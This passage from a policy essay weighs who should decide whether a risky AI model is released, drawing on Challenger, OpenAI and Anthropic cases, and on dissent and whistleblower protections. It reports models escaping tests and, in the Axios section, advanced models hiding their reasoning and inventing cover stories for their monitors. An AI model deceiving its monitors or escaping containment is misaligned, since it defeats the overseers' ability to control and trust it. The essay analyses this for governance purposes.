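Staff shares can also weaken a board. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The crisis had put at risk a deal that would have let many of them sell shares at a high price. The board hadn't dismissed him over a particular model, and the employees had reasons besides their shares to support him. Still, A's directors should expect a similar reaction if they overrule a popular chief executive, whatever powers the company's rules give them.

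### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it were too cold to work properly. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission to investigate, and its 1986 report is one of the best records of how an organisation handled its own engineers' warnings.

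In an appendix on the shuttle's reliability, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that because the shuttle did carry one, its chance of success had to be close to 100%. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

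On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature would fall far below freezing overnight. They advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, which also had the worst leak past a seal. NASA's booster managers challenged this advice. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice without polling the engineers.

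Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but the engineer Roger Boisjoly testified that on the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. They could show that cold made the seals slower to respond, but not that the seals would fail. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

Using the data from earlier flights better might have changed the outcome. The engineers and managers had looked mainly at flights with damaged O-rings, which had happened in both warm and cool weather. The commission also looked at the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with 3 of 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

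### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI company can't draw such a chart for a model it hasn't built, because it has no record to draw on. NASA's record was also too short to establish the overall risk. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which had a 79% chance of happening even if the engineers' figure was right. But the record was long enough to show a pattern in smaller failures, and the engineers knew the physical reason for it.

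The closest equivalent in AI is a company's record of models escaping from tests, such as the more than 80 temporary losses of control cited in California's complaint against OpenAI. Those incidents are useful evidence about current containment, but they are weaker evidence about a more capable model, which is more like a new rocket than another flight of the old one. After Challenger, NASA could also investigate, redesign the joint and fly again, which would be impossible after an irreversible loss of control.

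The lack of a record makes the burden of proof more important for A than it was for NASA. A's safety team can't prove that the new model is dangerous, and its capability team can't prove that it is safe. A will therefore scale if the objectors have to prove their case, but may wait for years if the people who want to scale have to prove theirs. A should choose between these rules before it has a model to launch. OpenAI's September guidelines require the training team to make the case for continuing, which is the right choice in principle.

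The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had accepted a little more damage to the seals after each successful flight, until damage seemed normal. In her account, they didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. If she is right, replacing a few managers wouldn't have prevented the accident. An AI company could come to accept growing risks in the same way if it treats every escape as one more bug to fix.

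### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model due for release within days, might help someone make biological weapons. At the time, he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the testers worked on the problem with outside biosecurity experts. They offered to work through the nights and finish in 72 hours, which would have kept the release on schedule. Amodei replied, "If you do that, you will not do a good job," and told them to take longer.

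After almost a week of work, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic released it slightly late, and Amodei called the delay "painful".

Here the chief executive, Amodei, was more careful than his staff and gave testers more time to look for danger than the proposed schedule allowed. At Thiokol, managers under pressure from a customer had asked engineers to prove the danger. But this account comes largely from Amodei himself, and the test results were what the company wanted, so we don't know whether he would have held the model back for months if they had been bad. A's six-month wait costs about $385 million a week, and a chief executive who would accept a one-week delay at that price might still refuse to wait 26 weeks.

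### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the time it published its guidelines on dissent reports. The three made their case public on October 8, 2026, in a letter they had sent to the company's safety oversight groups. In a reply the next day, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said it had parted ways with them the previous week after a thorough investigation. It said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information.

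According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that models' behaviour could still be monitored, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" and says its work requires a high degree of trust.

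Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the three allegedly mishandled. Even if they broke a reasonable rule for protecting secrets, their dismissals could lead employees who are unsure of the rules to tell evaluators less than the rules allow. The three say they fear that the company's communications about the case have already discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI could reduce this effect without revealing secrets by publishing what its staff may tell evaluators.

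### Employees who fear their own models

On November 24, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew the implications of a release feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

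OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. It said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so had drawbacks, and pointed to its delay in pretraining.

Two dozen people aren't a representative sample of companies that employ thousands, and worried employees are more likely than others to call a reporter. Their descriptions of particular models are still important, because few outsiders can test those models. Anthropic is right that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If A kept its model internal, fewer outsiders would see it, and A's executives would depend even more on what their employees were willing to tell them.

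### The case for leaving the decision to executives

A chief executive sees downsides to waiting that a safety team doesn't. If A waits, its best security engineers could leave, or it could break a contract that pays for next year's safety research. Patients and customers also go without whatever the model would have done for them. A safety team with a veto could refuse every launch without having to account for any of this, and few people would blame it for the lost benefits.

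Executives can also act quickly. In August, OpenAI's executives restricted work with Astra within a day, while a committee of outsiders might have needed a week to meet. Having one person decide also makes it clear who is responsible, which can be hard to tell when a decision passes through several committees.

These are good reasons to give executives a large role, but not to give them sole control over a danger that other people bear. A chief executive sees the company's own losses most clearly. Accountability also works badly for rare disasters. If 100 executives each took a 1% risk, about 99 would see no catastrophe and could claim they had judged well, while any executive who waited would have to explain a loss of $10 billion. If a risk did end in an irreversible catastrophe, there might be nobody left to hold the executive who took it to account.

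The argument from speed applies mostly to stopping. A could let its chief executive or head of safety halt a run at any hour, but require other people's consent to start or resume one. It could then react as fast as OpenAI did in August, and only starting or resuming would take longer.

### Sharing the decision

People without shares, like the trustees of Anthropic's existing trust, are obvious candidates to give that consent, but they can also have reasons to go ahead despite a risk. The NASA managers who pressed Thiokol to launch owned no part of a shuttle company, but they had a schedule to keep. A's trustees could be just as committed to the company's success, and they would depend on its executives for information. They would be more useful if the safety team sent them the five individual estimates and the dissent report directly, and if the model stayed off until they had voted.

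Embedded outside evaluators, as in Amodei's plan, could make sure that objections reach the people who decide. An evaluator listening to Thiokol's call could have told the officials who approved the launch that the engineers objected. But evaluators can't pass on objections that staff are afraid to raise, so the company also has to protect people who object.

Existing protections for staff who raise concerns are incomplete. Anthropic promises in its policy to protect staff who report violations from retaliation, accepts anonymous reports, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. OpenAI had to abandon such agreements in 2024, after it emerged that departing staff could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign. Any OpenAI employee can report a possible violation of its framework. But the person at A who puts the risk at 20% thinks the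 decision is wrong, even though everyone may have followed the rules. A dissent report gives that person a formal role, which a misconduct hotline doesn't.

California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. That list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who warns only an evaluator may have no protection under SB 53. Adding evaluators a company has formally engaged would be a small change to the law.

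Legal protection can work if the penalty for retaliation is large enough. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger and later told the commission investigating the accident what had happened. Thiokol demoted him. After members of Congress threatened its contracts, the company reversed the demotion and put him in charge of redesigning the booster joint that had failed. An AI company that sells to the government could face the same threat.

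A regulator could take the most important choices away from the company by setting the limit on risk and requiring the company to show that it stays within that limit. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want something like this. Anthropic's policy says it is probably best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so they can test models before deployment. OpenAI's request is weaker, because an institution that tests a model may not have the power to block it.

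A regulator would know less about the model than A's own staff and could be too slow or too close to the industry. It could also be in as much of a hurry as the company. NASA was a government agency and still rushed, and a government that wants to stay ahead of China may push for a launch as hard as any shareholder. The body that approves A's model should therefore be separate from any agency that wants to use it, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies airliners but doesn't fly passengers.
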